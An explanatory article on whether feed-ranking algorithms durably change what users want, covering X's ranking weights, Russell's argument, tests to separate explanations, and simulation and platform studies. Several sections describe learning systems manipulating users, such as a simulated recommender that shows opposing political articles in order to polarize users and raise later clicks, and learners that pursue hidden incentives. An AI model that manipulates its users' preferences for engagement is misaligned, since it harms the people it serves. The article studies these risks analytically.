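# Whether recommender algorithms durably change what users want

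## How feeds are ranked, and what would count as changing what a user wants

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders existing content for each user. These systems fill the feeds on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter). They rank items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares.

A common argument holds that recommender algorithms also change users' tastes and opinions, because a changed user may be easier to satisfy than the original one. This is hard to check because researchers usually start from a log of what people clicked or watched, and that log can change even when the person hasn't. Knowing how a platform builds a feed helps explain why.

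### From a stock of posts to a feed

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the big platforms' recommenders are far more alike than different. Most of them predict how a person will react to a post by looking at how people like her reacted to posts like it. The details are easiest to see at X, which published much of its code in 2023 and has released new versions since.

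No platform can score billions of posts while someone waits for a page to load, so a fast, rough step first selects a smaller set of candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the company's 2025 code and found that each request gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the notes to its code (X, 2026), X finds the latter by turning every user and post into a list of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

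A machine-learned model then uses the user's history of engagement to estimate, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to take each of a long list of actions. X's list includes liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting, which count against a post. Users generate a lot of this history. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

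The platform then boils the predictions down to one number per post. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's rule as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p_k is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and w_k is the weight on that action. Li and Gao point out that the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each action is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5. Copying a post's link to share it now has a weight of about 20, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). All these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes a post has already collected.

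An invented example shows how much the weights matter. It uses the following model predictions for one user and two posts, and leaves out all other actions.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0335 | 0.025 |
| Post B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.057 | 0.023 |

Post B ranks higher with the 2023 weights, but post A ranks higher with the 2026 weights. The user and every prediction about her are the same, yet her feed has changed, and her clicks will probably change with it.

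Other platforms use the same kind of ranking system with different targets. Facebook's score, introduced in 2018 as "meaningful social interactions", is also a weighted sum of predicted actions. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It switched from clicks in 2012, after ranking by clicks had led many uploaders to use misleading thumbnails.

After scoring the posts, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. It then sorts the list, mixes in advertisements and displays the result. The app logs which posts appeared and what the user did with each. The user's recent actions join the history that the model uses for later requests, and the platform also retrains the model on the accumulated logs, which can alter predictions for everybody. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behavior and that behavior becomes the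 data for later recommendations.

Outsiders can see the outline of this process but little of the live system. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company left out of its release, and these gaps are concentrated in the parts that filter and rank. So nobody outside the company can calculate why a user's feed in June differs from the same user's feed in January.

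### Russell's claim and a request for evidence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing a user's preferences to make the user more predictable than by finding items the user already likes.

If a person's interest wanders evenly over ten topics, a recommender that has to guess the current one will be right one time in ten. If her interest is narrowed to a single topic, the recommender will be right every time, with no improvement in its forecasting. Russell added an empirical premise, that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click. From there he drew the much broader conclusion that the consequences of click-maximizing feeds include the resurgence of fascism.

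In 2021 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anybody had evidence for this. The questioner accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do what Russell described, but doubted that existing systems were doing it. They argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be swamped by random noise and by the much easier gains from showing people things they already like.

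The questioner also distinguished changing what a viewer knows from changing what she wants, which Russell's passage conflates. A recommender that introduces a viewer to a new channel may get many later clicks from that channel, so a click-maximizer has a reason to introduce her to it. But the viewer has only learned that the channel exists, and she may want exactly what she wanted before. Evidence for Russell's claim would have to show that people want something different while their information stays the same.

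One reply pointed out that Facebook had experimented with making decisions about notifications using reinforcement learning, a training method that can give an action credit for its later effects. This is relevant to what platforms could build, but it doesn't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

Narayanan writes that users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 percent on TikTok. With rates this low, a more predictable user could well be worth money to a platform. But it is hard to believe that a system that forecasts individuals this badly could pick out which of today's posts will make a particular person slightly more predictable in three months. The questioner's doubt looks reasonable for such systems, though they might still shift people in the aggregate, or by accident.

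Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users is partly a formal question, and researchers have built simulations in which the incentive appears. Reasoning about incentives cannot establish whether people have in fact changed.

### One log, four explanations

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, write that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, an observer struggles to tell whether the system has learned more about them, they have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

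Dana, an invented viewer, watches 100 videos on a platform in a typical week in January, and 10 of them are political. In a typical week in June she watches 130, and 39 are political. The political share of her viewing has risen from 10 to 30 percent, and it stays there. At least four different explanations would fit this viewing record.

**Attention capture.** In spring the platform starts playing the next clip automatically and puts more weight on clips that people finish. Political clips are short and end on a teaser, so Dana lets them run. She spends more time on the app, and nearly all the extra time goes to politics. In the evening, she still chooses the same kinds of programs on her television as she did in January.

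**An updated platform model.** Dana has liked political videos for years. In January the platform had little data on her and rarely showed her any. It tried a few, she watched them to the end, and its estimate of her interest rose. Her 10 percent in January reflected what the feed contained then, and the feed now better matches the interest she already had.

A user's feed can change because she follows new channels. Dana subscribed to six political channels during a local election, all in one week in April. She never unsubscribed, and their uploads now take up a good part of her feed. Those subscriptions account for everything in the June log.

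**Dana herself has changed.** The change could be in a taste (she enjoys political argument more than she used to), a habit (she opens political clips over breakfast without thinking about it) or an attitude (she now believes politics matters more than she used to think, or has moved toward one side).

Two or three of these explanations will often apply to the same user. A new taste leads to new subscriptions, and improving the platform's model of a user makes it easier to capture her attention. The four are still worth distinguishing because Russell's claim requires that the user herself has changed, and the log alone is not enough to establish that.

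A little algebra shows why. Let q be the political share of the videos that the feed offers. Let a be the chance that Dana watches a political video when she sees one, and b the chance that she watches any other video. The political share of what she watches is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

In January, 10 percent of the videos the feed offers Dana are political, and she is as likely to watch a political video as any other, so 10 percent of the videos she watches are political. There are two simple ways that share could rise to 30 percent. The feed could offer 30 percent political videos while she is no more drawn to them than before, or it could still offer 10 percent while she becomes nearly four times as likely to watch a political video as any other. You cannot tell these cases apart from a log of the videos she watched.

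A platform that also logs what it displayed can calculate *q* directly. Even then, a rise in *a* doesn't prove that Dana's taste has changed. If the recommender gets better at picking political videos that suit her, she will watch a larger fraction of them even if her taste stays the same.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats the recommender and the user as two linked systems, each with an internal state. The recommender's state is its current estimate of the user, and the user's state includes her preferences. Each system receives only the other's output, so the user receives videos and the recommender receives clicks and watch time. An update to the platform's model and a change in the user's preferences are changes in different states, but both show up in the log as clicks. Dean and colleagues argue that standard designs make the two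 even harder to tell apart, because they treat a viewer's preferences as fixed and so fail to account for the recommender's influence on them.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Three interventions would help researchers distinguish between the four explanations in Dana's case, because the explanations predict different results. Researchers could switch her to a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts she follows, newest first, instead of ranking them by engagement. They could have her start again with an empty account. Or they could take her off the platform and ask her to choose from a fixed menu of videos.

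| Explanation | Chronological feed | Empty account | Fixed menu, some weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention capture | Political share falls back | High again almost at once, because autoplay and the ranking weights apply to every account | Same choices as in January |
| Updated platform model | Falls back | Starts at a newcomer's level, then climbs about as slowly as the first time | Same choices as in January |
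| Changed follows | Stays high | Falls, and stays low until Dana follows those channels again | Same choices as in January |
| Changed person | Falls partway: fewer political videos on offer, but Dana opens more of them and searches for others | Starts at a newcomer's level, then climbs faster than the first time | More political choices |

Switching the feed off is the easiest of these tests to arrange. Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling. The test is good at revealing changes in what a user follows, since the list of subscriptions survives the switch, but it is poor at detecting changes in what the user wants. If Dana now loves politics, she will still watch less of it when the feed contains less of it, and a researcher who looked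 only at her viewing could wrongly conclude that the ranking had not changed what she wants.

Clearing the watch history to create an empty account may leave much of the platform's model of the user in place. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough of X's code, the system keeps a lasting representation of each user alongside the recent history. A proper reset therefore requires a new account. The predicted difference between a slow climb and a fast one is also unreliable, because a platform that has improved its general model since January will learn any new user's interests faster.

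The remaining test, the fixed menu, gives the result that is easiest to interpret. In January, Dana picks ten titles from a list of 40, half of them political, shown in random order and without autoplay. In the summer, she picks ten from the same kind of list. Attention capture, an updated platform model and changed follows would all leave her choices the same as in January, so different choices point to a change in Dana. For example, if the platform's model merely caught up with an old interest, she will pick plenty of political titles both times.

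The second menu should come some weeks after she stops using the feed. A toy model from Dean and colleagues shows why. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video she has just seen, and her watch time equals the quality of the current video multiplied by her attention span. With quality fixed at 1, watch time settles at 2. If quality rises to 2, watch time climbs toward 8. When quality returns to 1, the next values are 4, 3 and 2.5, drifting back down to 2. Her attention span did change, but the change wore off. A test on the first day would detect a change that would be gone a few weeks later. Habits may well behave like this. Russell's argument depends on durable preference change, meaning change that remains after the exposure ends.

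Even a clear result on the menu would not show what caused it. There was an election between January and June, and elections make people watch politics, so Dana's choices might have changed without the feed. To isolate the feed's effect, researchers randomly assign people to the ranked feed or an alternative and compare what the two groups choose from the same menu at the end. Random assignment also means they don't have to measure everyone's tastes in advance.

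Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) propose a similar approach for the whole field in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*. They separate what users engage with, what the feed shows them and what they think, and they want an experiment for each causal link. To test whether engagement affects what the feed shows, a browser extension could play extreme videos in the background while researchers record the recommendations. To test whether the feed affects thinking, researchers would have to alter what people see and then survey them. The algorithm controls only the link from engagement to what the feed shows, while the other two depend on human psychology and the rest of society. At the time, Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists somewhere, with effects that may be small and inconsistent, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the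 full loop with real users. They also criticized many studies for treating behavior as preference, which assumes the answer to the question about Dana.

### Learning, welcome change and unwanted change

If Dana does choose more political videos in the menu test, it would be odd to call this harm without asking what kind of change it was.

Some of it may be ordinary learning. Dana may pick a title because she now recognizes the channel and knows it is good, the case the forum questioner wanted to set aside. A menu designed to exclude that case would use unfamiliar channels and describe every video fully. She may also have learned facts. If she learned from an accurate video that the council plans to close her local clinic, and has followed council news ever since, her beliefs have changed durably, but few people would object.

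Other changes go deeper than information and are still welcome. Ashton and Franklin analyze these using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person can enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish she didn't. She can also want a taste she lacks. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so that he wouldn't miss out on dishes that use them. A recommender that gave him that taste would benefit him. People also care how a change comes about. Dana might be glad that she follows politics but still resent that her interest came from a system built to keep her watching.

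A different approach limits how far and how fast a system may move people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural. Its concern is large or rapid shifts that the system drives, above all when they leave the person worse off. It measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system's actual policy and those expected under a baseline policy. Suppose the political share of choices from a menu rises from 10 to 30 percent among people with the ranked feed, and from 10 to 15 percent among similar people with a chronological one. The ranked feed then accounts for 15 points of its users' 20-point rise. The result depends heavily on the baseline, since a chronological feed, a random feed and no feed could each give a different number.

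Ashton and Franklin think that measures of this kind overlook whether users welcome the change. They object to an earlier proposal to penalize a recommender for shifting preferences away from where a random selection of items would have taken them, because it would also penalize the shifts users are happy about. They think only the user's meta-preferences can distinguish those shifts from the rest, but concede that a recommender might shift the meta-preferences too. By June, the months of viewing that produced Dana's new interest could also have produced her approval of it. Asking her in January would avoid that problem, but she would then be judging a taste she has never had.

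The practical course is to ask Dana about a change both before and after it happens. The change counts as endorsed if she wanted it beforehand and approves of it afterward, and as unwanted if she rejected it beforehand and regrets it afterward. Philosophers disagree about which answer should count when the two conflict, and no experiment can settle that. Her clicks cannot substitute for either answer, because she may click on guilty pleasures as readily as on any others.

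## Simulated recommenders: whether predicting the next click gives a reason to change the user

Russell's claim starts with an incentive, and simple arithmetic shows when a recommender has one. Suppose a recommender shows a user one item today and one tomorrow, and scores a point for each click. She clicks item A with probability 0.5 whenever she sees it, and seeing it doesn't change how likely she is to click either item later. She clicks item B with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it and 0.7 after that.

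A myopic recommender is trained only on the response to the next item or list. It shows A today because A's expected clicks are 0.5 and B's are 0.4. It shows A again tomorrow, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. A recommender that maximizes the total over both days shows B twice, for 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 expected clicks.

B's lead over two days is easily lost. If tomorrow's clicks count for a fraction γ of today's, B wins only when 0.4 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which requires γ above 0.5. If B works on only two users in three, and the recommender can't tell which, B's expected total falls to 1.0, the same as A's. A longer horizon helps B a lot, though. Over ten days, B gets 6.7 clicks and A gets 5.0.

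The incentive is to raise later clicks, so the arithmetic is the same whether B has changed the user's taste or only introduced her to a good channel.

### Incentives that a learner can miss

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender can cause it by changing its users' interests, or by driving some users away and leaving those who are easier to predict. Driving users away improves the click forecasts without changing anyone's tastes.

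Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the two-item example, the incentive to show B is present as long as later clicks count as good performance. It is hidden from the myopic recommender and revealed to the one that adds up clicks from both days. A learner can still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the effect is too faint to find in the data, which is roughly what the forum questioner suspected of real platforms.

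Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests" to find out which learners an incentive is revealed to. These tasks are so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the supervised version, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the error one step later, so it can lower the total error if that variance is more than about 0.25.

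Ordinary training passes this test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and moving away from zero would not reduce that error.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Each learner still trained in the same myopic way, with the same measure of error. But learners that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task afterward, so they scored better in the comparison and were copied. Learners in large populations often failed the test, since a larger population is more likely to include one that gives up immediate accuracy by chance. More frequent copying also made failure more likely.

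The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but having cooperated in the previous round adds a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to ignore future rewards entirely, so it should always defect. Simple learners did, but many learners cooperated under population-based training.

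Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also sometimes failed, even without any population or copying. In 10 of 30 runs it settled on mostly cooperating, although only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues had chosen to make this possible. The learner tends to repeat its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly follow earlier cooperative moves and come with better rewards. Its estimate of the value of cooperating now therefore wrongly includes the benefits of having cooperated before. As a result, a system can act as if it plans ahead even though nobody designed it to.

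### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which type of article she will click and puts one type at the top. Users of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article. Their interest in that article's topic also goes up, whether or not she clicked.

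They ran the feed 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. In the runs with it, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests moved earlier and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. This collapse, the most dramatic result, is a change in which users visit the feed. They set loyalty to change ten times as fast as interests, and the results held only when loyalty changed faster than interests.

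The extra shift also appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 percent. Below that, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training. If something similar holds outside the simulation, poor predictors can do little to exploit their influence.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices some accuracy to make its users easier to predict, it is in a different copy by the next step, and another learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with ten learners and copying at every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent in places. It didn't work in the news feed, where the copies diverged as their users changed, so a learner entering a new copy faced a different audience from the one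 it had learned. Context swapping made no clear difference to how far users shifted when population-based training was used, and mostly just slowed learning when it wasn't.

That failure matters because an actual platform is more like the feed than the unit tests, and separate groups of users do not stay interchangeable for long.

### Measuring how far a policy moves people

A simulation with explicit preferences allows a more direct comparison between short and long horizons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, whose team included Russell, represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and each item as a list x of the same length. The engagement from an item is the dot product

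r = u_t · x = u_t1 x_1 + u_t2 x_2 + … + u_td x_d

This is large when the item points in the same direction as the preferences and negative when it points the opposite way. In the experiment, preferences are directions on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random around 80 degrees and much less random around 270, so a recommender gets more engagement from users whose preferences are in those regions.

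The simulated users shift toward preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current ones. Carroll and colleagues took this behavior from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

Their measure of unwanted change starts from a "safe shift", a path of preferences that they are willing to trust. It takes the items that the user picked under the recommender and asks how engaging those items would have been for someone on the safe path:

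D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

A large D means the user now enjoys things her safe counterpart wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths. One keeps the starting preferences forever, and the other follows how preferences would develop under a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. Ashton and Franklin's objection to random baselines applies to the second path, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will sometimes penalize harmless changes.

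Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders trained on the next step only with those trained by reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. They trained each kind with and without a penalty, giving equal weight to engagement and to the two safe-path scores. The table shows cumulative results averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The two columns for D were calculated by subtraction from their reported scores.

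| Recommender | Engagement | D from starting preferences | D from random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender shifted users strongly away from where they began and gathered them in one region, as Russell's argument predicts. The myopic recommender moved them to the same region, with about half as much shift by this measure, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that a platform may not avoid the problem by sticking to next-click prediction.

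The penalty worked in the simulation, though it lowered engagement by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would notice it. D can be negative, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The negative value in the bottom row means the users' picks suited their starting preferences even better than their current ones.

A platform can't observe users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a model could infer them from past lists and choices. They fitted it to 7,500 short simulated histories. The model overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked the penalized version higher. *Constructive Alignment* suggests a stricter approach, with a fixed limit on total influence and another on the shift in any single step. Enforcing these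 limits would pose the same difficulty of estimating preferences that nobody can observe.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define manipulation of users in two parts. User tampering is *learnable* for a reinforcement learning recommender if the recommender can affect the user's hidden interests and would earn more expected reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

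In the two-item example, the recommender that plans over both days shows B first. If B had no effect on later clicks, the same training would make it show A first, so it exploits tampering. Read literally, the definition also covers a myopic recommender that merely follows the user. Once she has seen B, her click probability is 0.7 and the myopic system shows her B again, which it wouldn't do if B changed nothing. A stronger sign of the behavior Russell claims is a system that gives up clicks on its first recommendation to get more of them later.

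Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows such a sacrifice. A Q-learning recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking left-wing ones rises, up to 0.75.

The recommender learned a routine with roughly three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session mixing left-wing and centrist articles to identify what type of user she was. For the next quarter it showed her mainly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it showed her mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicked much more often. For right-wing users, it swapped the left-wing and right-wing articles. It did not use the routine on centrists,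 because its choices had no useful effect on them. It used the same routine on types of user absent from its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude rule got about as many clicks. They conclude that training can converge on tampering even when a safer policy would get about as many clicks, which is worrying for anyone who expects recommenders not to tamper when they gain little from it. But the crude rule also polarizes its users somewhat, because its ten random recommendations from three sources include three or four from the opposing side on average.

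### Drift without an incentive, and the assumption underneath

A recommender can change what users want a great deal even if it has no incentive to do so, just as a local radio station can shape a town's taste without anyone planning it.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyze this kind of drift mathematically. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, a common algorithm that balances trying new items against repeating successful ones. It treats each person's tastes as fixed, so it cannot plan to change them. In their model, however, people's tastes move toward whatever they see. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns the population's preferences correctly, but the more it repeats successful items instead of trying new ones, the more it can polarize users.

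Changing the objective wouldn't necessarily help. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) consider a platform whose goal exactly matches its users' welfare, but which learns more from some items than others because people react visibly to a controversial post and stay silent after an educational one. They prove that among algorithms with good long-run performance, some show an item more often when it draws more reactions, some show it less often, and some show it about equally. Two platforms with the same benign goal could therefore show users quite different feeds. The model holds users' tastes fixed, so it doesn't show whether these differences would change what users want.

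Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the former is often the better design, since people should be free to change their preferences when they hear a good argument.

In all the simulations where tastes drift, the researchers assumed that recommendations can move preferences. Krueger and colleagues emphasize that the shift in their simulated news feed happens "by construction". Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing effect into their simulated users, drawing on studies of people who saw opposing views on social media. Such simulations can show what a learning algorithm will do if users'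 preferences can be moved, but they provide no evidence about how movable those preferences are.

Whether a change lasts also depends on the model's assumptions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) places opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. In the long run, the opinion of a user who keeps consuming the feed settles at a weighted average of her innate opinion x₀ and the position u₀ of the recommended content, ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀. With x₀ = 0.2, u₀ = 1 and η = 0.8, that is 0.36. If she gradually cuts back her use, she returns to her innate opinion of 0.2, so the change isn't durable. In Krueger and colleagues' model, by contrast, an interest fades only when exposure to other topics crowds it out. Neither assumption is based on observations of real users.

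### How a myopic ranker can end up changing users anyway

If recommendations can change what people want, training the ranking model only on immediate responses doesn't make a platform safe, because the model is one part of a larger process. People and other software decide which model to keep, what data to train it on and how to combine its predictions. Each of those decisions can have the same effect that population-based training had in the unit tests.

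**A/B tests on retention.** A company shows two versions of its feed to randomly chosen groups of users and launches the one that does better. Suppose both versions are myopic, but one overestimates B's appeal and shows it daily, while the other shows A. On the first day, the A version gets 0.5 clicks per user and the B version gets 0.4. After two weeks, the B version has earned 9.5 clicks per user and the A version 7.0. The company launches the B version because more people click and return, even if no one there knows why they do.

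This selection is probably weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, where learners failed mainly when the population was large and copying was frequent. It also works only on effects that appear before the test ends, so a taste that takes a year to develop can't influence a two-week test.

Repeatedly retraining a recommender on its own logs can have the same effect. Suppose a simple model estimates a single click rate for B by pooling everyone who saw it. New viewers click at a rate of 0.4 and repeat viewers at 0.7. If a fraction f of B's showings go to repeat viewers, the estimated rate is 0.4 + 0.3f, which exceeds A's 0.5 once f is more than a third. From then on the myopic ranker shows B to everyone, including newcomers who would have preferred A, and that turns them into repeat viewers. This resembles the Q-learning error, because B's estimated rate includes the effect of earlier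 exposure. A better model that took each user's history into account would keep showing A to newcomers, but it would show changed users whatever they had come to prefer.

Somebody has to choose the weights in the sum that ranks posts. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used such hand-designed formulas and searched for good weights automatically. If the search selects weights based on outcomes over weeks, it can favor weights that change what users want, even though every prediction in the sum concerns only the next few seconds.

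People also choose which metric a recommender optimizes. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal measures of success. One tracked all the time people spent on the site, including time reading and posting comments, and the other was meant to capture "quality watch time". The company was still deciding how its new approach would work. An engineer who picks a metric because the resulting feed keeps people coming back is using judgment to make the kind of choice that a long-horizon algorithm makes by calculation.

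### Long-horizon training on real platforms

Some platforms no longer rely on such indirect routes. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), working mainly at Google and YouTube, wrote that most practical recommenders estimated only immediate engagement. YouTube had already started to look beyond it. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely when good results follow it.

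The system attracted attention after The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) quoted a talk by one of its creators, Minmin Chen. She called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with views up by nearly 1 percent across the site, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful in that period, and said the purpose was to correct a bias toward popular videos.

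Readers can easily take Chen's remark as a bigger admission than it is. In reinforcement learning, a "state" is the system's description of the current situation, so moving a viewer to a different state could mean getting someone who watches cooking videos interested in gardening videos too. The learned system also didn't control the whole feed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was one of many programs that nominated videos for a separate ranking model, and YouTube judged the system by time spent watching.

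YouTube later brought reinforcement learning into the ranking step. Wu and colleagues describe a system that YouTube launched first on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The system models a user who goes down a list and, at each video, clicks it, leaves or moves on. For each video it estimates the "lift", which is how much more reward will follow if she clicks that video than if she leaves. The best order then sorts videos by

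(p_click / (p_click + p_leave)) × lift

If items A and B from the opening example each carry a 0.1 chance that the user leaves, the fractions are 0.83 for A and 0.80 for B, so B ranks first once its lift is about 4 percent higher than A's. This production system can credit an item for what happens after the click, which the myopic recommender could not do.

The measured gains were small. In tests that ran for weeks, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over a hand-designed formula, and a better model of how people go through a list added 0.66 percent. YouTube trains the system continually on the past few days of user activity, so the system has little chance of learning a change whose benefit appears only next year. YouTube can also train many experimental versions at once, each on about 1 percent of traffic, so its A/B tests have many versions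 to select from.

Short-video companies have aimed at retention more directly, as the title of *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) suggests. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system designed to maximize the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024 Kuaishou gave it to a fifth of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. These gains count as a success at Kuaishou's scale but are tiny for the average user. They could come from a few people becoming lastingly attached to a creator, or from the system finding creators whom people already wanted to watch.

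The largest recent effect comes from planning over a much shorter horizon. In *RecoMind* (2025), a video platform tested reinforcement learning within a single session against a greedy one-step policy on 40 million users. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85 percent more videos, and views lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. This is close to a real-world version of the two-item comparison, and planning ahead clearly did better. But a session ends when the user closes the app, so attention capture explains these gains at least as well as a change in taste does.

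Pinterest rewarded later behavior without using a planning algorithm. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking model that learned to predict whether people would come back to images they had saved. In a two-month test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. The model only makes predictions, like any next-click model, but the outcome it predicts can be up to a week away. A model called "myopic" can therefore have a fairly long horizon, depending on which outcome the engineers chose.

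Long-term outcomes still make poor training data, and papers from 2026 show companies working around this. *SaFRO* (2026), on search in a short-video app, describes retention signals as coarse, noisy and delayed. Its system uses a substitute reward based on behavior around each search, and gives no reward when a user has to rephrase her query. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several such substitutes for Pinterest, on the grounds that no single one captures long-term value. Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, extend REINFORCE to whole sessions at the stage that selects candidates. Platforms are therefore optimizing over longer periods, but mostly only minutes, days or weeks longer, and every gain reported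 here is in clicks, viewing, return visits or a satisfaction score.

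## YouTube and radicalization: what viewing records and viewer experiments show

The best-known version of the claim that recommenders change people is about YouTube and the far right. In February 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that when users showed a political bias in what they watched, YouTube typically recommended videos that echoed the bias, often with more extreme views. A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In her account, watching Trump rallies led to recommendations for white supremacist rants, and watching videos about jogging led to recommendations for videos about ultramarathons. *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, the 2019 Times story that quoted Minmin Chen, was about Caleb Cain, who said he had been radicalized through YouTube.

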